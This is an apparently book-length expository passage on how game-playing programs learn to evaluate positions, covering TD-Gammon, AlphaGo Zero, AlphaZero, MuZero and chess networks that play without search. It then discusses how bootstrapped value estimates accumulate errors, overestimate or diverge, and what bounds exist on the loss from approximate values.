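A program can keep a table of values for every position in tic-tac-toe, but not in backgammon, which has more than 10^20 possible positions. A program would never visit most of them. Programs for larger games therefore use function approximation, calculating a position's value from its features with a formula whose numbers they can adjust.

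A chess program might score a position by adding up the pieces on each side, with one weight for each type of piece. If it keeps losing games in which it is a knight short, learning raises the weight of the knight. This changes the score of every position where one side has more knights, including positions that no player has ever reached. Don Beal and Martin Smith did this for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their programs started from random piece values and learned better ones entirely by playing against themselves, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017).

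A neural network can also learn its own features. It still extrapolates from the positions it trained on to estimate the value of a new one, so it can be badly wrong when the new position's resemblance to them is misleading.

### From hand-written scores to TD-Gammon

Claude Shannon described a hand-written evaluation for chess in 1950. He gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small adjustments for features such as weak pawns and freedom of movement. A side that has given up a bishop and a pawn for a rook is 1 point ahead. Deep Blue used the same approach with far more features, and so did Stockfish, a leading chess program of the 2010s. According to Silver and colleagues, the 2016 version of Stockfish added up weighted scores for king safety, trapped pieces, pawn structure and much else. Its developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic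 tuning. The premise is true for these programs, since people supplied the scoring.

In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that adjusted the weights of its evaluation so that its score for a position came closer to the score it got by looking further ahead. This was the first use of temporal-difference learning. Samuel chose the features himself, and his method did not learn from who won. It could therefore have produced an evaluation that gave every position the same score, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. Samuel guarded against this by fixing the weight for being ahead in pieces, which tied the other weights to something that usually leads to a win.

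Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned from the real result. Backgammon suited the experiment because search alone gets nowhere in it. There are 21 possible dice rolls at each turn and about 20 legal moves for each roll, so every step multiplies the possibilities by several hundred. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that takes a position and estimates the chances of each side winning a normal or a double game. The program rates every legal move with this network and plays the best one, for both sides. After each move it changes the network's weights w by

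```
Δw = α[Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k),   summed over k = 1 … t
```

Y(t) is the network's estimate at move t, and ∇Y(k) gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate at move k. After the final move, the actual result replaces Y(t+1). The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of each correction also goes to earlier positions. With λ at 0, the value spreads back one step per game, as in the table above. With λ at 0.5, the first run through the three-state chain would give C a value of 0.5, B 0.25 and A 0.125.

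The network started with random weights, so its first games were nonsense and could last thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 when people play. Tesauro was surprised that it learned anything. Within a few thousand games it had picked up basic tactics, such as hitting the opponent's exposed pieces. After 200,000 games, a version given only the number of pieces at each point on the board played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program Neurogammon, which had learned from expert games and used hand-made features. Even at 100 moves a game, 200,000 games contain only 20 million positions, fewer than one in a trillion of those that exist. The dice probably helped, because they lead even a poor player into varied positions.

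For the version that became famous, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the network's input, and later a shallow search. In 1991 this program lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. These samples are small for a game that depends partly on dice, but Robertie judged the program extremely close to the best human players and thought some of its strategies improved on theirs. TD-Gammon shows that a program can learn to evaluate positions without a teacher, although reaching the top level still took some human knowledge.

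Comparable success in chess and Go took another two decades. Programs that learned to evaluate chess positions still relied on features that people had designed. Silver and colleagues report that one of them, Meep, which used alpha-beta search, started from random weights, learned by self-play and beat international masters in 13 of 15 games. In Go, where hand-written evaluation had never worked well, AlphaGo first learned to imitate expert moves and then improved by self-play. It defeated the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

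### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero did not use the expert games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single neural network that takes the current board and the recent moves as input. It outputs a list of probabilities p, one for each possible move, and a value v between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win) for the player whose turn it is. Training starts from random weights and repeats four steps.

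1. *Search.* At every turn, the program runs 1,600 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search. The network's probabilities guide the search towards plausible moves, and its value output scores each new position.
2. *Play.* The program turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and chooses its move from them. For the first 30 moves it picks in proportion to the visits, which produces varied games, and after that it plays the most visited move.
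3. *Scoring.* When the game is over, the rules determine the winner. The program stores every position with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. *Training.* The program draws batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network so that v comes closer to z and p comes closer to π. The next games use the improved network.

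After every 1,000 training updates, the new version of the network plays 400 games against the best version so far and replaces it only if it wins more than 55% of them.

Within the search, each simulation moves down the tree by choosing the move a with the highest value of the PUCT formula:

```
Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))
```

Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, P(s,a) is the probability the network gave the move, and N counts visits. The sum runs over all moves b from s, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and the program has run 100 simulations, 90 of them through a move with a probability of 70% and an average value of 0.2. That move's total is 0.2 + 0.7 × 10/91, or about 0.28. A move that the search has not yet tried starts with Q at 0. If the network gave it a probability of 5%, its total is 0.5 and the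 next simulation goes to it. At 1%, its total is only 0.1, so the search passes over it for now. The second term grows as the other moves are visited, so the search can still try a move later even if the network underrated it.

Training minimizes a single quantity, the loss:

```
l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²
```

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. A single result is a crude label, since a player can reach a winning position and then lose through a mistake 50 moves later. But the estimate that minimizes squared error is the average result. If the program wins 60% of the games that pass through a certain type of position, the best v is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The noise in single games thus averages out into a graded judgment. The second term shrinks as p approaches π. If the network gave a move 10% and the search settled on 60%, training raises the 10%. The last term keeps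 the network's weights, θ, small, so that the network is less likely to memorize individual games. (Its constant c is a different one from that in the PUCT formula.)

The loop improves play because search usually chooses better moves than the network does by itself. Training the network on the search's choices gives the next search a better starting point. The counter game shows the same process on a small scale. Under the larger-number policy, a counter at 4 with two moves left is worth only 11, because the policy doubles to 8 and then has to add. Comparing the next states shows that 7 is worth 14 and 8 only 11, so the policy switches to adding at 4. Now 4 is worth 14, and a second round of comparison changes the opening move. This works only if the player considers 4, even though the old policy always opened with 5. For the same reason, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to its next-move probabilities,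 so that the search can try any legal move.

The three-day training run comprised 4.9 million games. Each game had at most 722 moves, so even counting every position in every search, the program evaluated fewer than 10^13 of Go's roughly 10^170 positions. Its predictions still carried over to games between human professionals. Their average error in predicting the results of those games was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for a network of the same design trained on human games. Always predicting even chances would give 0.25. The program matched the professionals' moves less often than the other network did, so it hadn't simply rediscovered the human style of play. The finished program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

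The program's own estimates determined some of the results it trained on, because it resigned games to save time when its estimate fell below a threshold. If it resigned too early, it would learn to score winnable positions as lost. To limit this, Silver and colleagues made it play 10% of games to the end and adjusted the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games it could have won.

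### What AlphaZero and MuZero removed

AlphaGo Zero still relied on two facts about Go. A Go position keeps its value when the board is rotated or reflected, so the program trained on all eight versions of each position. Every game also had a winner. AlphaZero, its successor, dropped both assumptions, since pawns move in only one direction and chess games often end in draws. Its value output predicts the average result, with a draw counted as 0. It also dropped the 400-game test for new networks and kept updating one network. Silver and colleagues used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, except for the amount of exploration noise, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

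AlphaZero played chess without a hand-written evaluation, opening book or tables of solved endgames, all of which Stockfish had. It beat Stockfish in a 100-game match without losing a game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

AlphaZero needed the exact rules during its search to work out which position each move leads to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which uses a learned model for this instead. MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns what the program observes, such as the board or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state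 and the immediate reward. The third predicts move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does, but from a hidden state, so the search runs entirely on hidden states.

To train these parts together, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has actually played, feeds in the real actions for five steps and compares its predictions with what followed. The hidden state doesn't have to contain enough information to redraw the board. It only has to produce good predictions of reward, value and moves. In board games, the target for the value is the final result, as before. For video games on the Atari, a console from the 1970s, where a game can last half an hour and points come in along the way, the target is

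```
z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν
```

where u₁ to uₙ are the rewards the program actually received over the next n steps and ν is the search's estimate of the value after that. This lies between Monte Carlo estimation, which would use real rewards all the way to the end, and one-step TD learning.

During a search, MuZero has no list of legal moves for imagined positions and no signal that an imagined game is over. It learns not to consider moves that never occur in the games it trains on. A search may continue past the end of the game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same value. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go.

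### What still came from outside

None of these programs was free of outside help.

| Program | Score of intermediate positions | Effect of each move | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, Stockfish (2016) | Written and tuned by people | Rules | Rules |
| TD-Gammon | Learned, with hand-made features in the strongest versions | Rules | Rules |
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Learned | Rules, in play and in search | Rules |
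| MuZero | Learned | Learned for search; the real game in play | The real game |

MuZero had no rules inside its search, but it still learned from a game that enforced them. The environment listed the legal moves in the current position, carried out the chosen move and reported the rewards. All the learning programs could also start again easily and as often as needed. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games, which would take more than 13,000 years at one game a day. In Atari, MuZero used about 20 billion frames, or over ten years of continuous play. A version that searched old games again with its latest network used only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. It scored lower, but its median score was still about seven times that of human testers. The amount of outside experience a program needs therefore varies, but in these cases it was always large by human standards.

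Engineers also had to choose a rule for the final score that a computer could apply without a human referee. The usual ways of counting territory in Go give no clear result if play stops before the boundaries are settled, as often happens in games played by beginners or an untrained network. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with a scoring rule that gives a definite result for any board, and used the Chinese rules only for the matches.

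Self-play also helps because the opponent is always about as strong as the program, so the program can learn from wins and losses at every level of skill. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every time and learns almost nothing from the results. Most tasks don't provide an evenly matched opponent, and a program that attempts a very hard one may fail every time, like a program on the chain that never reaches the final reward.

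The premise is false if it means that every judgment along the way needs an outside source. Nobody told AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero how good an unfinished position was. AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions better than any human player from the rules, a great deal of computation and the results of 4.9 million games, which would fit into about 0.6 megabytes at one bit each. A weaker version of the premise holds for all of these systems, because something outside the program determined what counted as success. In these games, that scoring was exact, took little computation and could be repeated millions of times. A company that wants to learn from the results of ten-year research projects has no such way to score them, and learning values from results does not provide one.

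## What games show about learned scoring, search and scale

AlphaGo Zero learned to score positions and used search to choose moves, so its victories don't show how much each contributed. Researchers test this by switching off the search and letting the network choose moves by itself.

They usually report the difference in Elo points, the rating scale of competitive chess. If one player's rating is D points above another's, its expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

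```
1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))
```

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points means 76% and 400 points means 91%. Ratings from different groups of players are not directly comparable.

### Strength with the search switched off

In their paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues reported a rating of 5,185 for a larger version of the program that had trained for 40 days. Its network alone, always playing the move to which it assigned the highest probability, reached 3,055, so search added 2,130 points. The AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 used search and had a rating of 3,144. AlphaGo Zero's network therefore came close to the rating of a program that had beaten a professional, without looking ahead.

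Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made a similar comparison for chess. They tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method, in three ways:

| Program | Network picks a move directly | Network scores the position after each legal move | Search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
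| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Looking one move ahead added 126 to 215 points, and 400 simulations added another 440 to 478. A better network also made a large difference. Leela's network came within 178 points of AlphaZero with search while picking moves directly.

### Chess without search

Ruoss and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a network could play without searching. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess, containing about 530 million different positions. Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in each position, taking up to 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the network scores every legal move and chooses the best.

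The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with 400 simulations (95.6%). Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorization can't explain the result.

Such a network is strong evidence against the premise that a good choice requires evaluating the whole tree. But it still depended on search, because it learned to approximate the results of searches Stockfish had run in advance on other positions. Stockfish also helped a little during play. When the network gave its five best moves a winning chance above 99%, it could keep making moves without finishing the game, so Stockfish checked the position and picked one of the five. In a tournament among programs, the network scored 2,299, while the version of Stockfish that labelled the data scored 2,711. Ruoss and colleagues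 think a network trained this way is unlikely to play much better than the program it learned from.

The rating of 2,895 is at grandmaster level, but the same network reached only 2,299 against other programs on Lichess. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer the word "master" for networks of this kind. They point out that Lichess ratings run higher than ordinary tournament ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

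Newer networks play better with less computation. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 191 million parameters on games that Leela had played against itself with search, so no other program had to label the positions. The network reached 2,374 points, compared with 2,299 for Ruoss's network on the same scale, and used less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Much of the improvement came from a design that represents how the squares of a chessboard relate to each other. The full Leela engine was also more than 100 points stronger with this network than with an earlier one of similar size, so search still benefits from better scoring.

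A network without search struggles most with long forced sequences. Miłosz and colleagues tested Monroe's network on positions with a forced checkmate and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move was correct.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

Part of the decline comes from having to find more moves in a row. But if a mate in five becomes an ordinary mate in four after the first move, these figures imply that the network finds that first move only about 75% of the time. Further training by self-play, still without search, raised the success rate for mates in four to about 81%.

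### Trading training for search

Jones (2021) measured how far training can replace search in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. The experiments used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Hex can be played on a board of any size, and a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so the highest possible rating on those boards is known. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them, and had the snapshots play each other.

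Between random and perfect play, every tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, regardless of board size. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of their games. Jones notes that the odds would be the same if each player picked one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won.

Jones also found that strength rose smoothly, without any sudden jump that might have meant a network had learned a key insight. This is some evidence against Lunt's view that breakthroughs are discontinuous, although Hex has unusually simple rules.

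Each step up in board size multiplied the training needed for perfect play by about seven. This growth is exponential but far slower than the growth in possible positions. Going from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each black, white or empty, which multiplies the number of ways to fill the board by 3^17, or about 129 million. On the 9×9 board, a network learned to match MoHex in just under three hours on one graphics card.

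Jones then varied the amount of search during play on the 9×9 board. Ten times as much training made up for a cut in search by a factor of about fifteen, so a network that needed to examine 150 positions per move needed only about 10 after the extra training. Jones had expected that replacing this much search would take far more training, because search has to improve only the current move while training has to improve the network's judgment of every position it may meet. But a program is trained once and searches at every move, so replacing search with training is worthwhile for a program that plays many games.

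### Search outside and inside a language model

In AlphaZero, a separate program runs the search and calls the network when it needs a score. A language model could instead write the search out as text. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024; presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) compared the two approaches.

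The model is a transformer with 2.7 billion parameters, built on the architecture of Gemini, Google's language model. It learned only from text records of chess, Chess960 (chess with a shuffled starting position), Connect Four and Hex. Given a position, it writes out the legal moves and an estimated chance of winning for each. It can also write out the position that results from a given move. Existing game engines supplied the winning chances for training.

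For *external search*, Schultz and colleagues ran Monte Carlo tree search with the model's scores. Except in Hex, the model also predicted the new positions and legal moves, so the search didn't need the rules. Even on randomly generated chessboards unlike anything in real games, the model predicted the next position correctly 99.6% of the time.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Chess960 | Connect Four | Hex |
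|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,367 | 1,278 | 98 | 713 |
| 100 | 1,435 | 1,377 | 342 | 884 |
| 250 | 1,542 | 1,432 | 428 | 1,002 |
| 500 | 1,592 | 1,506 | 445 | 1,048 |
| 1,000 | 1,633 | 1,561 | 499 | – |
| 2,000 | 1,707 | 1,602 | – | – |

These Elo ratings are comparable only within a column. Zero is the strength of a simple tree search that has no trained network and plays random moves to the end of the game. The share of the model's strength that comes from search differs greatly between games. In chess, the model was 1,367 points above the simple search without doing any searching itself. In Connect Four, it was only 98 points above, and most of its final strength came from search.

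For *internal search*, Schultz and colleagues trained the model further on search trees written as text, with candidate moves, replies, scores and a final choice. The model then produced a whole tree in one response, without another program to keep track of the search. They tested trees with up to four moves per position and two levels of lookahead, and the model played better with larger trees. In one position the model at first rated the wrong move highest, but it found the only winning move after following its three best candidates a step further. The model was weaker at finishing games, so they stopped each game once one side had an advantage worth at least 12 pawns.

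Harth argued that language models lack a specialized thought assessor. This model had an ordinary language-model architecture, yet it learned to compare lines of play and revise its choice, which suggests that assessment doesn't need special architecture, at least in board games. But the model learned from engines that could score any position. Schultz and colleagues say that good value functions for general conversation remain an open problem, so the experiment doesn't address Harth's doubts about reasoning that is hard to verify.

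### Do chess networks look ahead internally?

A network that plays well without an external search might recognize patterns, or it might work out future moves within its own layers. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such calculation in a Leela network with 15 layers. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept only those that Leela solved and a weaker network could not. This left about 22,500 positions in which simple rules of thumb probably weren't enough.

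Leela keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues replaced the numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's piece would land on its *next* turn, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's numbers in one of the middle layers typically had an effect as large as lowering the probability of the right move from 50% to 13%. They also found a component that passes information from this later square back to the square of the immediate move, and they trained a small program to read the player's move after the opponent's reply from the network's internal numbers, which was right 92% of the time.

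A critic on LessWrong argued that a network that had memorized patterns several moves long would produce all the same results. He tested Leela on chess compositions, artificial problems that look unlike ordinary games, and kept 1,895 with exactly one winning move. Leela chose that move in slightly more than half. If it had calculated the win, its value output should also have shown a high chance of winning. But that output averaged around 40% in the mating problems it solved and 30% in those it didn't. Leela also did better on longer mates than on shorter ones, the reverse of what one would expect if it were calculating.

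A researcher from the look-ahead study replied that these problems were so hard that Leela probably got many first moves right by luck, which is why the study had excluded moves that a weaker network could find. The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. The critic accepted that look-ahead might contribute occasionally, and the researcher thought it plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength came from it.

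The results on longer mates also depend on the test. The critic counted only the first move of composed problems, whereas Miłosz and colleagues required the full solution of ordinary puzzles and found that performance fell steeply as the mates got longer. Calculation would produce that decline, but longer patterns are also harder to recognize, so the result doesn't settle the dispute.

Later experiments support Jenner's basic finding and show its limits. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves up to seven half-moves ahead (counting each player's move separately), though the seventh was faint. When Cruz disturbed the squares in one winning line, the network often switched to another, which suggests it had represented both. The effects varied greatly with the type of position.

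Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong even though one of its middle layers favours the right move. The network showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles too, but its last layers replaced the solution, often a sacrifice, with a safer move. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened the network's bias towards safe moves, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A large enough external search also recovered the right moves. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe an even simpler failure, in which a Leela network ranked another move above an immediate checkmate that a search one move deep would have found. The network gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%.

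So these networks represent some future moves and use them, at least in sharp tactical positions. Nobody has measured how much of their strength comes from this. The networks are also poor at checking the result, which is one reason an external search still adds hundreds of points.

### Shallow planning in four-in-a-row

General-purpose language models often write at length about what might happen next, but they may not use this reasoning to decide what to do. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using a game in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4×9 board. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty cell. They held a tournament of 27 models and analysed the 14 whose complete reasoning they could read. They used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 passages of reasoning into search trees, listing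 each move a model considered and the replies it imagined.

The models' average maximum depth ranged from 1 to about 3.5 half-moves, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people. Models that wrote larger trees won more often, but the advantage came from considering more first moves. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves, depth made no measurable difference.

They then tried to predict each choice from the tree. One formula used the full tree, working backwards from the deepest positions as minimax does, and another scored only the position right after each candidate move. The shallow formula predicted better for every model. When only one of the two was right, the shallow formula was right 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times.

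Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and let them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

This is good evidence that the models' choices depended little on the deeper lines they had written. But a paragraph about a candidate move may already include an evaluation the model reached by looking further ahead. If so, deleting the deeper analysis would change nothing. The estimate for people is indirect, since it comes from fitting a model to their moves. The analysis also leaves out proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which took part in the tournament but whose reasoning is available only in summary.

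The DeepMind study makes it less likely that language models have an inherent limit. Its model learned from written search trees in which the scores of deeper positions determined the choice of move, and it played better with larger trees. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar approach, rewarding models for using what they find further ahead.

### When a curve flattens

Jones's curves flatten because the networks reach perfect play, which no method can improve on. On a larger board, the same method has room to improve again.

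AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also improved very little late in training, but probably for a different reason. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) studied how AlphaZero's strength in Connect Four and Pentago depends on computation and network size. If the same relationship holds in Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have become stronger in the same training time, and the lack of late improvement would be due to network size. Neumann and Gros caution that the relationship may differ in these larger games.

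A test can also become too easy to measure further improvement. Stockfish solved all 10,000 puzzles in Ruoss's set when it had 1.5 seconds per position. Chess itself can still show improvement. Monroe and colleagues compare their gain of over 100 points with the roughly 46 points Stockfish gained between versions 16 and 17, after 14 months of development. Nobody knows how far these programs are from perfect play, because nobody has solved chess. But computers have worked out the right result for every endgame position with very few pieces. *Road to Perfection* (2021) examined Leela's errors in these endgames and found types of position that still caused it trouble.

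As search increases, each extra unit of computation adds less playing strength. In the DeepMind study, doubling the number of simulations from 250 to 500, then to 1,000 and 2,000, added 50, 41 and 74 points in chess and 74, 55 and 41 in Chess960. Even if every doubling kept adding 50 points, a gain of 500 would take about a thousand times the computation. Jones found that the gains from search in Hex eventually taper off for a fixed network. These results are good reasons to improve the network as well, but they don't show that learning and search together have a ceiling below perfect play.

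### What games provide

All of these experiments relied on exact rules and the ability to restart at will, which games offer and most tasks lack. Stockfish could label billions of moves, and Jones could play about 700 million games just to compare the networks.

Games have clear results, which also makes bad training easier to detect. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of Monroe's network only on chess puzzles. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the largest improvement in their study, but it became about 258 points weaker in full games. If they had measured only puzzle accuracy, this network would have looked like the best in the study.

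## How learned values go wrong when rewards are far away

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero trained their value estimates on the results of finished games, which largely kept a wrong estimate for one position from becoming the training target for another. Longer tasks often don't allow this, because a program may have to learn before the task is over, and a single final result gives little information about a choice made thousands of steps earlier. The usual alternative is bootstrapping, which updates each estimate using a later one. The strongest technical argument for a ceiling is that bootstrapping works badly when rewards are many steps away, so learned values fail on the tasks that are too long to search.

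### How errors spread backwards

Suppose a chain of states leads to a reward of 1, with no discount, and a network's estimates are always 0.01 above their training targets. The network values the last state before the reward at 1.01. That value becomes the target for the state before it, which the network values at 1.02. A hundred steps from the end, the estimate is 2, twice the true value, even though each estimate is only 0.01 from its target. Errors of random sign would partly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.1. A discount also limits the total error. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the total cannot exceed 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, however long the chain is.

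In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured this build-up on a simulated combination lock, a row of states with two actions in each. One action moves the program forward and the other sends it back to the start, and the program loses a point for every step until it reaches the end. They trained two versions of DQN, a standard value-learning program, on data that covered all states evenly. One version took its targets from the next step and the other from 64 steps later.

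On locks of 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version got worse faster than the other version as the lock got longer. Its estimates were much further from the true values, and its errors grew with distance from the end. Checking only how well the estimates matched their training targets would not have revealed this problem, because both versions matched them about equally well. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all.

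### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

A program learning the value of playing well usually assumes that it will take the action with the highest estimated value. That estimate tends to be too high, even if the estimate for each action is right on average. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the fourth, so it averages 0.5. With ten such actions, the highest estimate averages 0.998. Bootstrapping passes this excess back to the previous state, where another choice among noisy estimates adds to it.

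Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, using one to pick an action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the average in the example is 0, the correct value. In practice both sets come from much the same experience, so some bias usually remains.

A program that can act corrects its overestimates by trying the overrated action and getting a worse result than it predicted. In *offline* reinforcement learning, a program learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, so it cannot make this correction. If the records contain no example of an action, the program has no direct evidence that its estimate for that action is too high. Offline methods therefore usually keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

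### When estimates grow without limit

Bootstrapping can also make estimates diverge. Suppose state A leads to state B, B leads to the end, and there are no rewards, so both states are worth 0. A program estimates A's value as w and B's as 2w, where w is a single adjustable number that starts at 1. If it updates only A, the rule is

```
w ← w + α(γ · 2w − w)
```

With a step size α of 0.1 and γ of 0.99, w grows by 9.8% per update and passes 11,000 after 100 updates. Each increase in A's estimate raises B's estimate by twice as much, so the target rises faster than A's estimate.

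The failure depends on combining bootstrapping, function approximation and off-policy data (data that another policy produced), which researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three prevents the failure in this example. If the program trains A on the real final result, w shrinks by 10% per update. If it stores separate values for A and B, raising A's value no longer raises B's. If it learns from its own visits, it reaches B as often as A, and each update at B cuts w by 40%, which outweighs the growth at A.

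Many practical systems combine all three and still work. A common safeguard is to take the targets from a copy of the network that changes more slowly. This keeps the targets from diverging immediately, but it doesn't guarantee accurate values.

### What an error in the values can cost

Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, calculated how much a program can lose if every value estimate is within ε of the truth and it always takes the action that looks best. (This is called a greedy policy.) At worst, the estimate for the state after the best action is ε too low, and the estimate after the chosen action is ε too high. The chosen action can then be worse by 2γε. The same can happen at every later step, with each loss discounted:

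```
2γε + γ · 2γε + γ² · 2γε + … = 2γε / (1 − γ)
```

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, one choice costs at most 0.0198 and all of them together 1.98.

That bound takes the accuracy of the values as given. Approximate value iteration calculates the values by repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to all states, and each round can add a new error of up to ε. These errors can build up to ε/(1 − γ), or 1 in the example, and the greedy policy can turn a value error of 1 into a loss of 198. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give the general bound on this loss as 2γε/(1 − γ)².

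If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100. A loss of 1.98 is about 2% of that, while a bound of 198 guarantees nothing, because the program could never lose that much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the smaller bound as 198%, which means 1.98 rather than 198, and calls it "pessimistic but finite".

A more careful proof can't lower the 198, because Scherrer and Lesner give an example that reaches it. In their row of states, moving towards the start carries no penalty and staying put carries one. In each round of the calculation, the error makes one state look worse by ε and the next one better by ε, and this pair of errors moves one state further along. Eventually, staying looks as good as moving in a state where the penalty for staying is almost 1.98 per step, and a program that stays there forever loses 198.

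Losses in practice are usually smaller than these bounds, partly because real errors are unlikely to be so well coordinated. The bounds also count the worst state, even if the program never reaches it. Errors matter only when they change the program's choice. In the counter game, the best opening move is worth 14 and the other 13, so errors below half a point do no harm. Scherrer and Lesner proved that a program can reduce the bound by cycling through the policies from its last few rounds instead of using only the newest. In the example, cycling through ten policies lowers the bound from 198 to about 21, and cycling through a hundred lowers it to about 3.

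But Singh and Yee warn that a program can fail completely even when its loss is small. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 500 steps away is worth 0.0066 now. If the program's value estimates are off by 0.01, they may not show whether it can reach the goal. Raising γ to 0.999 makes the reward worth 0.61, but it also multiplies the factor 1/(1 − γ) by ten. Distant rewards therefore require either very accurate value estimates or fewer steps between updates.

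### When a good formula for the values is not enough

A program might avoid these problems if it had a compact description of each state from which a simple formula could calculate the value. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved that it may still need an exponential number of attempts. Their construction works as follows:

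1. The program makes a series of left-or-right choices, so the possible paths form a tree. One ending gives a reward of 1 and all the others give 0. With 30 levels of states, there are 2^29 endings, over 500 million.
2. Every state gets a description, a list of numbers that acts as a direction in a space with many dimensions. Such a space has room for an enormous number of directions that are almost perpendicular to each other, so the lists can be fairly short.
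3. At each level, a weighted sum of these numbers approximates every value. If the weights equal the description of the state on the winning path, the sum is about 1 for that state and close to 0 for the rest.
4. The program doesn't know the weights. When it reaches a losing ending, it learns almost nothing about the others.

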